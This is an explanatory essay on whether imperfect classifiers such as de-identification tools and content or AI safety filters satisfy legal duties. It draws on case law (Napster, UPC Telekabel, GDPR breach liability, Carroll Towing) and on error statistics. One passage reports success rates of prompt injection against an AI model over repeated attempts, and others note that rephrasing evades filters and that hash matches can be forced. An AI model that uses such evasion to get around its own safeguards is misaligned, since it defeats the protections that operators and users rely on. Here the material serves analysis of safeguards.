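# Can Probabilistic Classifiers Satisfy Legal Duties That Expect Reliable Safeguards?

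## What classifiers get wrong and what legal duties ask of them

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories using patterns it has learned from examples. Hospitals use classifiers to strip names from patient notes, social media companies to find unlawful posts, lawyers to sort evidence, and AI developers to block dangerous requests. In each of these settings, the law may require a safeguard that works. Classifiers work most of the time, and better engineering lowers their error rate but doesn't bring it to zero. A compliance officer, regulator or judge therefore has to decide whether a tool that fails in some share of cases meets the legal requirement.

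De-identification and content filtering come up repeatedly. De-identification means removing or replacing the details that show whom a record is about. A hospital that wants to share doctors' notes for research runs a program over the text to find identifiers such as names, dates and phone numbers, and any that the program misses stay in the shared copy. Content filtering means finding unlawful or dangerous posts, images, messages or requests so that the operator can block, remove or report them. Items the filter misses reach their audience, and innocent people can lose their accounts when it wrongly flags their content.

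### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers compute a score before they assign a label. OpenAI (2026) describes one in the model card for its Privacy Filter, a free program that finds personal information in text. For each word or piece of a word, the program computes the probability that it belongs to a name, an address, a phone number, one of five other sensitive types, or ordinary text. It then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole passage. Tools that look for grooming (adults soliciting children for sexual purposes) work similarly. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), they rate a conversation on several characteristics and combine the ratings into an overall probability.

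A classifier gives each item a probability, such as 0.7, and acts on items that score above a threshold that the operator chooses. Raising the threshold means that fewer innocent conversations go to a moderator but more grooming goes undetected, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores of harmful and harmless items do not overlap.

A large language model used as a classifier often gives only a yes or no, with no score to adjust, but its operator faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, had language models de-identify 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. When they added a list of local identifiers, such as the hospital's abbreviation and staff pager numbers, to one model's instructions, the share of identifiers it found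 rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, but the share of its redactions that were correct fell from 88.1% to 80.7%.

**Recall** is the share of the items a classifier should catch that it does catch, and the **miss rate** is one minus recall. **Precision** is the share of the classifier's flags that are right. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags. People often confuse it with precision, which is a share of all flagged items rather than of all harmless ones. The **base rate**, which is how common the target items are among everything the classifier processes, connects precision and the false positive rate.

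### A million messages

Suppose a filter screens a million messages, 100 of which are harmful. Its 95% recall and 1% false positive rate sound good.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All messages | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 95 harmful messages and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the harmless messages, which comes to 9,999 because there are so many of them. Of the 10,094 flagged messages, only 95 are harmful, so the filter's precision is about 0.9%.

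Now change only the base rate. If 100,000 of the million messages were harmful, the same filter would catch 95,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,000 others, and its precision would be 91%. The general formula is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If 100 in a million messages are harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half the flags to be correct.

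Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides the problem. The filter in the table is 99.0% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.99%. Google's documentation advises developers against using accuracy where one class is rare, for the same reason. A lawyer can therefore learn almost nothing about a filter for rare harms from a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy".

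Real base rates can be far lower than the one in the example. The European Commission reports that Microsoft processed 9.6 billion content items in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as child sexual abuse material, or 2.7 per million. The true share is presumably somewhat higher, since this counts only what Microsoft identified. The report also relays a statement by Thorn, a maker of detection tools, that its classifier can run at 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if roughly one item in ten is abuse material. At Microsoft's proportions, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about a thousand wrong flags for every two or three correct ones.

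This mistake is easy to make, and officials make it. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that EU courts and legislators have struggled to account for base rates in dealing with mass screening. Britain's National Crime Agency seems aware of the problem. It asked that test datasets for detection tools have an explicit ratio of benign to illegal content, according to the *Annex 7 summary of consultation responses* from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

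The effect also appears in practice. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave four AI models the content rules of the social network Bluesky and asked them to judge posts that human annotators had already labelled. On posts that Bluesky's own system had flagged, 84% of which were unsafe, the models' precision was 0.87 or 0.88. On randomly drawn posts, 2.7% of which were unsafe, it fell to between 0.31 and 0.55. Recall also fell, from about 0.97 to between 0.58 and 0.67. Recall does not depend on the base rate, so the unsafe posts in the random sample were apparently also harder to recognise. There were only 27 of them, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but a test set full of flagrant violations evidently makes a classifier's precision and recall look better than they would be on ordinary posts.

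### How far recall travels

A classifier's recall depends on the dataset it is tested on. In OpenAI's own tests, Privacy Filter had a recall of 98% on one synthetic benchmark and 79.5% on a collection of synthetic legal and medical questions. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, ran the same tool, untuned, on notes by intensive-care nurses, and it found 33% of the identifiers.

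Some of that gap probably comes from different definitions. OpenAI trained the filter to look for details tied to private individuals, while Burkin scored it against the list of identifiers in United States health privacy rules, which includes hospital admission dates and much else. That explanation would not help a hospital that had relied on the 98% figure. OpenAI warns in the model card against treating the tool as a guarantee of anonymization or compliance, and recommends testing it on local data first.

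### Rules, fingerprints and people

No error-free alternative to learned classifiers is available, because the three older methods that compete with them also make mistakes.

Keyword and pattern rules are instructions that a person writes, such as to delete anything shaped like a phone number or block any message containing a given word. Anyone can read them and predict what they will do, but they handle context poorly. On the Houston cancer notes, Palacios and colleagues found that pattern rules alone had 96.4% precision and 57.4% recall. The rules dealt well with identifiers that have a fixed shape but missed those a reader recognises only from the surrounding sentence. Two purpose-built systems that use trained models reached 76% and 80% recall, and the language model with the best overall balance reached 96%.

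Rule-based programs do not always perform worse, though. In Burkin's tests, one called deid, with word lists built for the nursing notes, found 97.3% of the identifiers in them, and no newer configuration beat it by a statistically significant margin. Philter, another rule-based program, found 91% of the identifiers in the same notes, but identifiers made up only about 7% of what it removed.

Hash matching recognises copies of known files. The operator computes a digital fingerprint (a hash) of each image in a database of illegal material and compares the hash of every upload against that list. Perceptual hashes, which the widely used tool PhotoDNA produces, still match after small changes such as a different resolution. Hash matching does not analyse what a picture shows, so it cannot find new material, however blatant, and an operator needs a classifier to do that.

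Hash matching makes fewer errors within its narrower job. According to the European Commission, human reviewers declined to confirm 10 of the 1,834 items (0.54%) that Google's hash matching flagged in 2024. At Yubo, a social app that reported on its detection of new material and grooming, moderators took no action on 13% of the cases flagged as grooming. The Commission's table labels both figures as false-positive error ratios, but each is a share of flags, or one minus precision. Neither figure measures how much the tools missed.

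The most quoted figure for hash matching is much more favourable. The Commission repeats Hany Farid's estimate, from 2019 testimony to the United States Congress, that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is at most one in 50 billion. EDRi (2024), a digital rights group that campaigns against message scanning, calls the figure unverified and points out that PhotoDNA users such as Cloudflare have shown how easily one can force a false match. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) also reports that an attacker can build a harmless image that matches an illegal one's hash, or alter an illegal image so that it no longer matches. An error rate measured on ordinary files is therefore a poor guide to how hash matching performs against someone who is trying to cause errors. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) allows for errors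 by telling services to check samples of both what their hash matching flagged and what it let through.

Many lawyers would treat human review as the gold standard. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared how well professional reviewers and AI models identified videos unsuitable for advertisers. The humans were more accurate overall, but their recall in one category was 0.96, against 0.95 for one of Google's Gemini models, and in two other categories the Gemini models equalled or beat them.

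People do worse on contested material. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets and found that 0.29% were hateful. None of the classifiers they tested had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. But the annotators agreed only moderately about what counted as hate, so part of the classifiers' measured error is disagreement among the annotators. The scores were still useful for deciding which tweets people should review first, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% when ranked by score.

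Annotators' oversights also affect the labels researchers use to grade the models. In the Houston notes, language models redacted 414 items that the trained annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these, which the study had first scored as model errors, and judged every one a genuine identifier that the annotators had missed. The reviewed items came from the ten notes with the largest discrepancies, so the other 365 may include real mistakes by the models.

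It is fairer to compare a classifier with whatever the organisation would otherwise use than with a perfect safeguard, but this comparison does not always show which is better. On the random Bluesky posts, the platform's existing combination of software and moderators had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, so it made no wrong flags in the sample but missed nearly nine in ten unsafe posts. The AI models caught about five times as many unsafe posts, but between 45% and 69% of their flags were wrong. Which is better depends on which error matters more, and that cannot be settled with statistics. Sometimes the alternative is to do nothing. If a hospital declines to share its notes, no identifiers leak, but whatever the research would have found is lost.

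### A duty of result and a duty of care

How much an error counts legally depends on the terms of the duty. An organisation breaches a duty of result whenever the forbidden outcome occurs, however much care it took. A duty of care requires reasonable, appropriate or best available steps, so an organisation can meet it even if harm follows.

Contract law has long distinguished a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. Under Article 5.1.4 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, the first requires a party to achieve the result, and the second requires it to do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances (reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*). Lawyers in continental Europe call much the same thing as the second duty an "obligation of means". According to drafting commentary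 on Trans-Lex, an online collection of transnational commercial law, the distinction came from only certain legal systems, so not every statute can be expected to use these labels. The United States health privacy rules put something like both duties into a single provision. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lets a hospital treat a record as de-identified if listed identifiers "are removed", or if an expert finds the risk of identification "very small".

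If the operator owed a result, it failed with each of the five harmful messages that got past the filter, and raising recall to 99% would only have reduced the failures to one. Better software alone is unlikely to prevent every failure, since none of the tools in Burkin's tests found every identifier in any of the three collections. If the operator owed care, the five messages are residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards have been applied. The dispute is then about whether 95% recall was good enough given the tools on the market, whether a lower threshold would have caught the five, and how many more harmless messages it would have flagged on top of the 9,999.

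## Working out what kind of duty applies

Few legal texts state whether they impose a duty of result or a duty of care, so readers have to infer it, mostly by asking four questions.

1. What outcome does the text forbid, and for which items? "Shall prevent X" makes the outcome the duty, while "shall take measures to prevent X" makes the measures the duty. The choice of items matters too, because it fixes what recall is a share of. A filter can do well against a list of known songs and badly against all unlawful copies.
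2. Does an adjective qualify the safeguard? "Reasonable", "appropriate" and "effective" all leave room for some misses, though not the same amount of room. The adjective may also govern only one part of the duty.
3. Who has to prove what? If nobody kept test records, the party with the burden of proof loses.
4. Is a single failure a breach? If it is, volume defeats nearly any classifier. A filter with 99% recall that meets 100 forbidden items has only a 37% chance of catching them all, assuming that its misses are independent. The answer may lie in a defence somewhere else in the law and not in the text that creates the duty.

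The answers can pull against each other within one document, as they did in the order that closed Napster.

### Napster and the 99.4% filter

Napster was a music-sharing service. The songs stayed on users' computers, and Napster ran the central index that other users searched to find them. Record companies, music publishers and several musicians sued it for copyright infringement. In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed that the plaintiffs should have a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a defendant until the case is decided, but told the trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, to narrow the one she had issued.

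Patel's revised order of 5 March 2001 exists in several near-identical versions, including the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Metallica v. Napster, Inc* (2001). For each work, the plaintiffs had to give Napster the title, the artist, the name of at least one file containing it and a certificate that they controlled the rights. Napster then had three business days to start checking the names of all files as users logged on, and to "prevent the downloading, uploading, transmitting or distributing" of the listed works. The order does not qualify the word "prevent". It uses the phrase "reasonable measures" only for the search for variant spellings, which it requires of both sides. It does not state whether one missed song would be a breach.

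Napster's first filter compared file names with two lists, one of artists and titles and one of known infringing files. In its first compliance report, Napster (2001) predicted "some leakage" because users name their own files. One outside program was already translating file names into pig Latin to get them past the filter. The filter also blocked too much, since blocking Metallica's recording of "Enter Sandman" would also block Pat Boone's cover. Napster's lawyers wrote that the alternatives were a far broader filter or closing the system, which they called "the only sure way to prevent variant leakage".

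The plaintiffs tested the filter by searching for exact artists and titles, and said they could still find over 70% of their works. In its third compliance report, dated 3 April, Napster (2001) said the figure for those searches was zero after further fixes. But at a hearing a week later, Patel called the situation "disgraceful" and said that "maybe the system needs to be closed down", according to Hits Daily Double, a music trade site.

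In late June Napster switched to audio fingerprinting, which recognises a recording from the contents of the file, so renaming the file no longer gets it past the filter. Fingerprinting is related to hash matching and is not a learned classifier, but the legal argument about a classifier's errors would have been the same. Some listed works still got through. Napster suspended file transfers on 1 July to tune the database, and on 11 July asked Patel for permission to restart.

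Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* reported that by then it was blocking 99.4%, and that Patel held this was insufficient. Napster's lawyer, Steven Cohen, told her that the engineers never expected to reach zero. The music industry's lawyer replied that even one unauthorised song could reach millions of people. Cohen also gave a more favourable figure, an error rate of 0.02%, based on monitors finding only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files on the service.

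The two percentages measure different things. The first appears to be recall on the works that the plaintiffs had listed, because Napster (2001) said in a statement that day that it was over 99% effective at screening out these "noticed works". The 0.02% is a share of all the files on the service, so it falls whenever users add lawful files, even if the filter gets no better. A miss rate of 0.6% would still amount to nearly 1,900 works on Napster's list, which held about 311,000 pairs of artist and title by April.

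Judge Patel ordered Napster to keep file transfers off. She said that "the standard is, to get it down to zero", and both Napster and press reports described her demand as 100% success. But in the same remarks she asked for a "sufficient degree of reliability" and "every effort", which is the language of a demanding duty of care.

On 18 July the Ninth Circuit issued a two-sentence order staying the shutdown until the appeal was decided. The stay did not overturn Patel, although Pollstar's *Napster Can Go Back Online* described it that way. Napster did not use the stay to bring back its free service. *Napster to Remain Offline, Court Says* (Hyman, 2002) reports that it spent the following months testing a paid one.

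The Ninth Circuit upheld both the injunction and the shutdown on 25 March 2002. Napster had complained of a "zero tolerance" standard. According to the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc*, the standard covered only works that the plaintiffs had properly listed, and Napster had to "do everything feasible" for those works. This is milder than zero tolerance, because a filter that missed only songs that no available method could catch would seem to comply. Yet the court also approved the shutdown because the new filter had "failed to prevent infringement of all" the listed works, and it did not fully reconcile the two statements. The best reading is that the misses showed Napster was not yet complying, and that feasibility determined what it still had to do. Patel had found that Napster could do more to improve the filter, and the appeals court accepted her finding.

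Several features of the case made near-perfection inadequate, and most of them will be missing from other cases. No trial had found Napster liable, but the courts had already decided that the plaintiffs' case was strong enough for an injunction, and Napster was under a court order that named it. The plaintiffs had told it which works to block. Copyright law also makes a business liable for infringement that it profits from and could stop, and the Ninth Circuit held that Napster therefore had to use its power to police the index "to its fullest extent". Appeals courts give trial judges wide latitude over the terms of an injunction, so the decision allowed Patel to insist on more but does not require every judge to do so.

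The case is therefore poor authority for the claim that the law treats 99.4% recall as inadequate. An operator is in a different position if its statute requires "reasonable measures" and no court has yet ordered it to do anything. Cohen was probably right that no filter reaches zero, but this did not help him, because Napster could obey the order by staying closed. For other operators too, the technical impossibility of a perfect filter is a weak defence where the law allows a regulator or judge to shut the service down.

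### An outcome order with a defence

Thirteen years after Patel's order, Europe's highest court considered an order that also prescribed an outcome, and accepted much less than perfection.

Two film companies found their films on a streaming site and asked the Austrian courts to make UPC Telekabel, an internet provider, block its customers' access to the site. The commercial court in Vienna ordered UPC to do this by blocking the site's domain name and IP addresses. A higher court removed the specified method and imposed an obligation to achieve a particular result, leaving UPC to choose the means. UPC objected that customers could get around any block and that some blocks were too expensive. Austria's Supreme Court then asked whether EU fundamental rights permit such an order.

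In *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that imperfect measures can satisfy an order to block a website, under certain conditions. The kind of duty depended largely on Austrian enforcement law, which let a provider avoid a fine for disobeying the order by proving that it had taken all reasonable measures. The order was therefore worded as a duty of result but operated as a duty of care, with the burden of proof on the provider.

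The Court accepted that it might not be possible to end the infringement completely, and noted that nothing in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes intellectual property inviolable. But it still required the measures to prevent access or, at the least, make it difficult and seriously discourage customers from trying.

That standard differs from recall because it depends on how much trouble a determined user has to take, which a test on ordinary traffic doesn't measure. A classifier that catches 99% of dangerous requests as people usually phrase them might well fall below the minimum standard if anyone can defeat it by rephrasing, while one with lower recall might meet it if evasion is laborious. The Court was dealing with website blocking, so applying its standard to classifiers is an extrapolation, but "effective" is a common word in statutes and the judgment is one of the few to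 give it a specific meaning.

The Court also required blocking to be "strictly targeted", so that it did not affect people using the provider's services to reach lawful information, and required national law to let those people challenge it in court. A provider that lowers its threshold to avoid liability to copyright owners may therefore breach the requirement that protects its own customers.

UPC's lack of control over the infringement explains why it got so much more latitude than Napster better than the Court's stated reason does. The Court said that the provider "is not the author of the infringement", but one could say the same of Napster, whose users did the copying. Napster ran the index that made the copying possible and could remove any entry, whereas UPC carried traffic to a site with which it had no business relationship. The European judges also weighed copyright against a provider's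 freedom to run its business and its customers' freedom of information, which the 2002 Napster opinion does not do.

### When a leak is not proof

Data protection law gives a clearer example of a duty of care. In July 2019 the media reported that intruders had broken into the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data about millions of people had appeared on the internet. Many of them sued, and a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had owed them (*Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, C-340/21; Court of Justice press release *Cybercrime*, 2023).

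The agency was a "controller", the General Data Protection Regulation's term for an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 32 requires controllers to take security measures "appropriate" to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Did the leak alone show that the agency's measures were inappropriate?

The case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) explains that a breach does not by itself show that the controller's security measures were inappropriate, but the controller must prove that they were appropriate, and the court must examine their substance. Mondaq's *ECJ rules on liability and compensation in the event of cyberattacks* reports that a breach alone is not proof because the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and does not require controllers to eliminate it.

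For the operator of a classifier the second half matters more. Suppose a hospital's de-identification program leaves a patient's name in a shared file, and a court treats the program as one of the hospital's security measures. The leaked name would not settle the case. But the patient would not have to explain what was wrong with the software either. The hospital would have to show why it chose that tool and threshold, how the tool performed on its own notes, and what it did about the misses it knew of. A hospital that never tested the program could lose even if the program was good. A supplier's brochure would probably not rescue it, since the court has to look at the substance. (Whether the shared file still counts as personal data at all is a separate legal test.)

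Under the same judgment, a controller may also have to compensate people for an attack by outsiders unless it proves that it was not responsible for the damage, and fear of misuse of their data can itself count as damage (Pingen, 2023). Product liability can be stricter still, since a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect even if it was not careless.

### When the law requires a better filter

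"Appropriate" and "reasonable" leave open how much safety is enough. American courts' well-known approach to this question comes from a case about a barge.

In January 1944, a group of barges broke loose in New York Harbor. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had left the evening before. Was the owner careless to leave the barge unattended?

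Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He noted that the wartime harbour was crowded, tugs were constantly moving barges and January days are short, and he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

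For a classifier, the question is usually whether the operator should have bought a better one or set it differently, which means comparing the extra cost with the extra harm avoided. The filter in the earlier example screens a million messages, 100 of them harmful, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Suppose each harmful message that gets through causes $5,000 of damage on average. A better filter with 99% recall and the same false positive rate would stop four more harmful messages and avoid $20,000 of damage. The operator is negligent not to use it if it costs an extra $12,000 per million messages, but not if it costs an extra $30,000.

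The operator could instead reach 99% recall by lowering the old filter's threshold. Suppose this raises the false positive rate to 3%. The filter would then flag about 20,000 more harmless messages, and if each takes $1.50 of a moderator's time, the burden is $30,000. Under the formula, the operator does not have to make that change but must buy the $12,000 upgrade, which achieves the same recall.

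The same setting can be reasonable on one platform and negligent on another, depending on the base rate of harmful messages. If 100,000 of the million messages were harmful, the better filter would stop 4,000 more of them and avoid $20 million of damage, and the lower threshold would also be well worth its cost.

The example leaves out the people whose harmless messages the filter blocks or delays. In Hand's case, B was the burden on the barge owner, and nobody else had much to lose from the precaution, but much of the burden of a content filter falls on other people. A court could add their losses to B or treat them as a separate limit, as the Court of Justice did for UPC's customers. More generally, the commentary beside Hand's opinion on Justia, a legal website, calls the formula "somewhat misleading" because people can value each of the three variables in many different ways.

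That weakness becomes serious when the harm is rare and extreme. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $5 million a year and makes a $100 billion catastrophe less likely. If it lowers the yearly probability by one in a million, it avoids $100,000 of expected damage, and the formula does not require it. If it lowers the probability by one in a thousand, it avoids $100 million, and the formula does require it. There is no record of past catastrophes to show which estimate is right, so the result depends on someone's guess. The threat of damages is also a weak incentive here, because no company can pay for a loss many times larger than everything it owns.

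A defender of the formula can reply that it still shows what the parties are arguing about. In the example, the safeguard breaks even if it lowers the risk by one in 20,000, since its $5 million cost is that fraction of the $100 billion harm. A court could ask whether the developer had good grounds for believing the reduction would be smaller, and a developer that had never looked into it would have no answer. This seems right, but it works only if someone carries the burden of proof. It also gives legislators a reason to write specific precautions into law for such harms, as well as relying on negligence.

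### What each duty word asks a classifier to show

Several phrases fall between "prevent" and "reasonable", and lawyers tend to treat them as interchangeable, but they call for different evidence. "State of the art" compares a safeguard with the best tools now available, so a classifier can fall behind without changing. In Article 32, however, it is only one factor alongside cost and risk. "Very small", from the United States health privacy rules, limits the remaining risk, whatever the safeguard cost.

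The table gives a starting point for each phrase. A definition in the statute or a regulator's guidance takes priority over the table, as does a defence in the enforcement rules.

| Words in the text | What they usually require | Evidence a classifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Prevent", "remove" or "ensure that no", with no qualifier | The result itself | Checks showing that no covered item got through; high recall is not enough |
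| "Everything feasible" | The most that current methods can do | Tests showing that no available tool or setting would have caught the missed items, and a record of prompt fixes |
| "Effective" | Real protection, though not perfect protection | Recall on live traffic, and tests by people trying to get around the filter |
| "State of the art" | Performance in line with the best current tools | Comparisons with rival tools on the same data, repeated as new ones appear |
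| "Appropriate" | Care in proportion to the risk | A written risk assessment, test results on the operator's own data and reasons for the threshold |
| "Reasonable" | Precautions that cost less than the harm they avoid | The cost, recall and false positive rate of the alternatives, with an estimate of the harm from each miss |
| "Very small risk" | A ceiling on residual risk | An estimate of the chance that what the classifier misses leads to harm, which recall alone does not give |
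| "Strictly targeted" | Little or no effect on lawful use | The false positive rate, the number of people wrongly affected and a working route for complaints |

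## Measuring the errors that matter to the duty

Suppose a hospital wants to share 10,000 patient notes with researchers. Each note contains ten identifiers, and a vendor reports that its de-identification program has 99% recall. The vendor measured recall per identifier, on its own test data. The hospital's duty concerns records and the patients in them, so it has to work out how many of its own notes will still identify someone. This requires several adjustments, most of which make the figure worse.

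### From identifiers to records

A note is clean only if the program catches all ten identifiers. If misses are independent, so that missing one identifier makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another, the chance of a clean note is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 90.4%. The other 9.6%, about 960 of the 10,000 notes, still contain at least one identifier. In general, for records with n identifiers each,

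share of records that leak = 1 − recallⁿ.

| Recall per identifier | Records that leak, 10 identifiers each | Records that leak, 50 identifiers each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Fifty identifiers per note is realistic, since the Houston cancer notes that Palacios and colleagues used averaged 53 marked identifiers each. One language model reached 97.5% recall with local instructions. At that rate, about 74% of such notes would leak at least one identifier if misses were independent.

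Misses often cluster in particular notes. The hospital's program misses 1,000 of the 100,000 identifiers. If each miss falls in a different note, 1,000 notes leak one identifier each. If the program fails completely on certain notes, perhaps because a scanner garbled them, the same 1,000 misses expose all ten identifiers in only 100 notes. Clustering therefore affects fewer people but does more harm to each of them.

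In *Morpheus*, Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) counted both the identifiers their program missed and the records that leaked. The program removed 96.59% of the identifiers in 500 synthetic Greek discharge notes. With about 16 identifiers per note, the formula predicts that 42% of notes will leak at least one, and 210 of the 500 (42.0%) did. Just over half of the missed identifiers were the hospital's own name in the letterhead, but this clustering by type hardly affects how the misses spread across notes.

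Whether 42% is the right figure depends on what the duty covers. Only 10.4% of the notes kept anything linked to the patient, usually a vague date such as a month and year, and only 0.6% kept a complete item such as a relative's phone number. A vendor could honestly quote the lowest figure and a regulator the highest, so the hospital has to settle what the duty covers before it looks at any test results.

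*Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports* shows how far the number of leaks can differ from the number that identify someone. Of 71 reports that contained names, 13 still contained part of a name after redaction. Experts judged that one of these leaks identified a person directly, two did so indirectly, and the other ten would not let anyone identify the person. Their judgement helps an operator who must keep the risk of identification low, but is little use to one who must remove every name.

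An average score can even improve while the safeguard gets worse. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (Brundage, 2026) used the share of documents with at least one missed identifier as its main safety measure. Adding many synthetic notes without identifiers to the training data raised the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, but caused more documents to leak identifiers. The leak rate also depends on which documents are counted. One model missed identifiers in 6.32% of all documents, but only 29% of the documents contained any, so the rate among those was about 22%.

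### What a test of a given size can show

The vendor's 99% is an estimate. Suppose it comes from a test in which the program missed three of 300 identifiers. A test on another 300 might have produced one miss or six. Using the standard Wilson method, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 0.3% to 2.9%, which means that the method would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. At miss rates in that range, between 3% and 25% of the hospital's notes could leak an identifier.

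A classifier that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications. A test of 300 items with no misses supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, and a test of 3,000 with no misses supports a claim that it is below about 0.1%.

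*Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* describes an audit of 400 de-identified Japanese patient narratives that found no apparent direct identifiers. By the rule of three, up to 0.75% of narratives could still contain one, or 750 in a release of 100,000. This bound assumes that the sample was random and that the auditors missed nothing. But the sample came only from the more common cancer types, and only about 30 of the narratives were read by two auditors.

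The margin-of-error formula in most introductory textbooks fails here because it gives a margin of zero when a test finds no errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that, on small yes-or-no tests, 95% intervals computed with the bootstrap, a popular resampling method, contained the true value only 82.5% of the time, compared with 95.3% for Wilson intervals. A lawyer who sees "100% recall" with no margin of error should ask how many items were in the test.

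The items also have to be reasonably independent. Three thousand identifiers from 60 notes by the same few doctors provide much less evidence than 3,000 from different sources. When Palacios and colleagues had ten notes relabelled, 22 local terms accounted for 227 identifiers that the annotators had overlooked.

For recall, n counts only the items that the classifier should catch. If 100 messages in a million are harmful, a random sample would need about 30 million messages to include 3,000 harmful ones, and people would have to label all 30 million. Testers therefore build test sets rich in harmful items, but those items may differ from the harmful ones in real traffic.

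Even large test sets can reveal little about very rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a system causes harm in 1% of cases, requiring 299 clean tests keeps the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. But even 100,000 clean tests reveal little about whether a harm occurs once in 100,000 cases or half as often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would probably not appear in such an evaluation, but it would happen about a thousand times in a billion queries.

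Kaur's solution is a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. If unsafe systems fail the test 90% of the time and safe ones fail 10% of the time, a single pass provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. Those rates are illustrative, and someone would have to show that a real test achieves them. Still, a regulator would do better to ask how well a test distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones than how many prompts it contains.

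### When people can try again

A miss rate describes one attempt, but someone who wants to get past a filter can make many. If a filter has 95% recall, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are usually correlated, since a filter that blocks a request once will tend to block similar ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of an older Anthropic model against instructions hidden in the material it reads. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten tries and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Assuming independence therefore overstated the risk at 100 tries, though that risk was still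 about thirteen times the single-try rate. Actual risk can also exceed what independence predicts, because people who learn from each refusal may succeed more often on later tries.

The same prompt can produce different results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times through a language model and found that a single run matched the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. A test that runs each prompt once can therefore record a refusal that the next user to send that prompt would not get.

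The operator can change these odds without improving the filter. If it suspends anyone whose messages are flagged three times, a person with the same 5% chance per try must succeed within the first three tries, and the chance of getting something through falls from 64% to 14%. But innocent users accumulate flags too. At a 1% false positive rate, someone who sends 300 harmless messages will more likely than not reach three flags, so the operator would have to count only flags close together in time or check them before acting. If the duty requires an "effective" safeguard, the useful figure is the share of determined users who succeed within a realistic number of tries, with suspensions and other limits switched on.

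### Two filters in a row

Operators often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 5% of harmful items and their errors are independent, together they miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If they fail on the same items, they miss 5%, and the second filter has added nothing. The correct formula is

joint miss rate = first filter's miss rate × share of those misses that the second filter also misses.

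To find the last term, the operator has to run the second filter on items that the first one missed, rather than use the second filter's overall recall.

*NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records* reports that a program left 147 of 12,472 identifiers in real notes, a miss rate of 1.18%. A second pass with the same process left 41. If the errors in the two passes had been independent, about two would have remained. The second pass was still worth running because it removed 72% of the remaining identifiers, but multiplying the miss rates would have underestimated the number left by a factor of more than 20.

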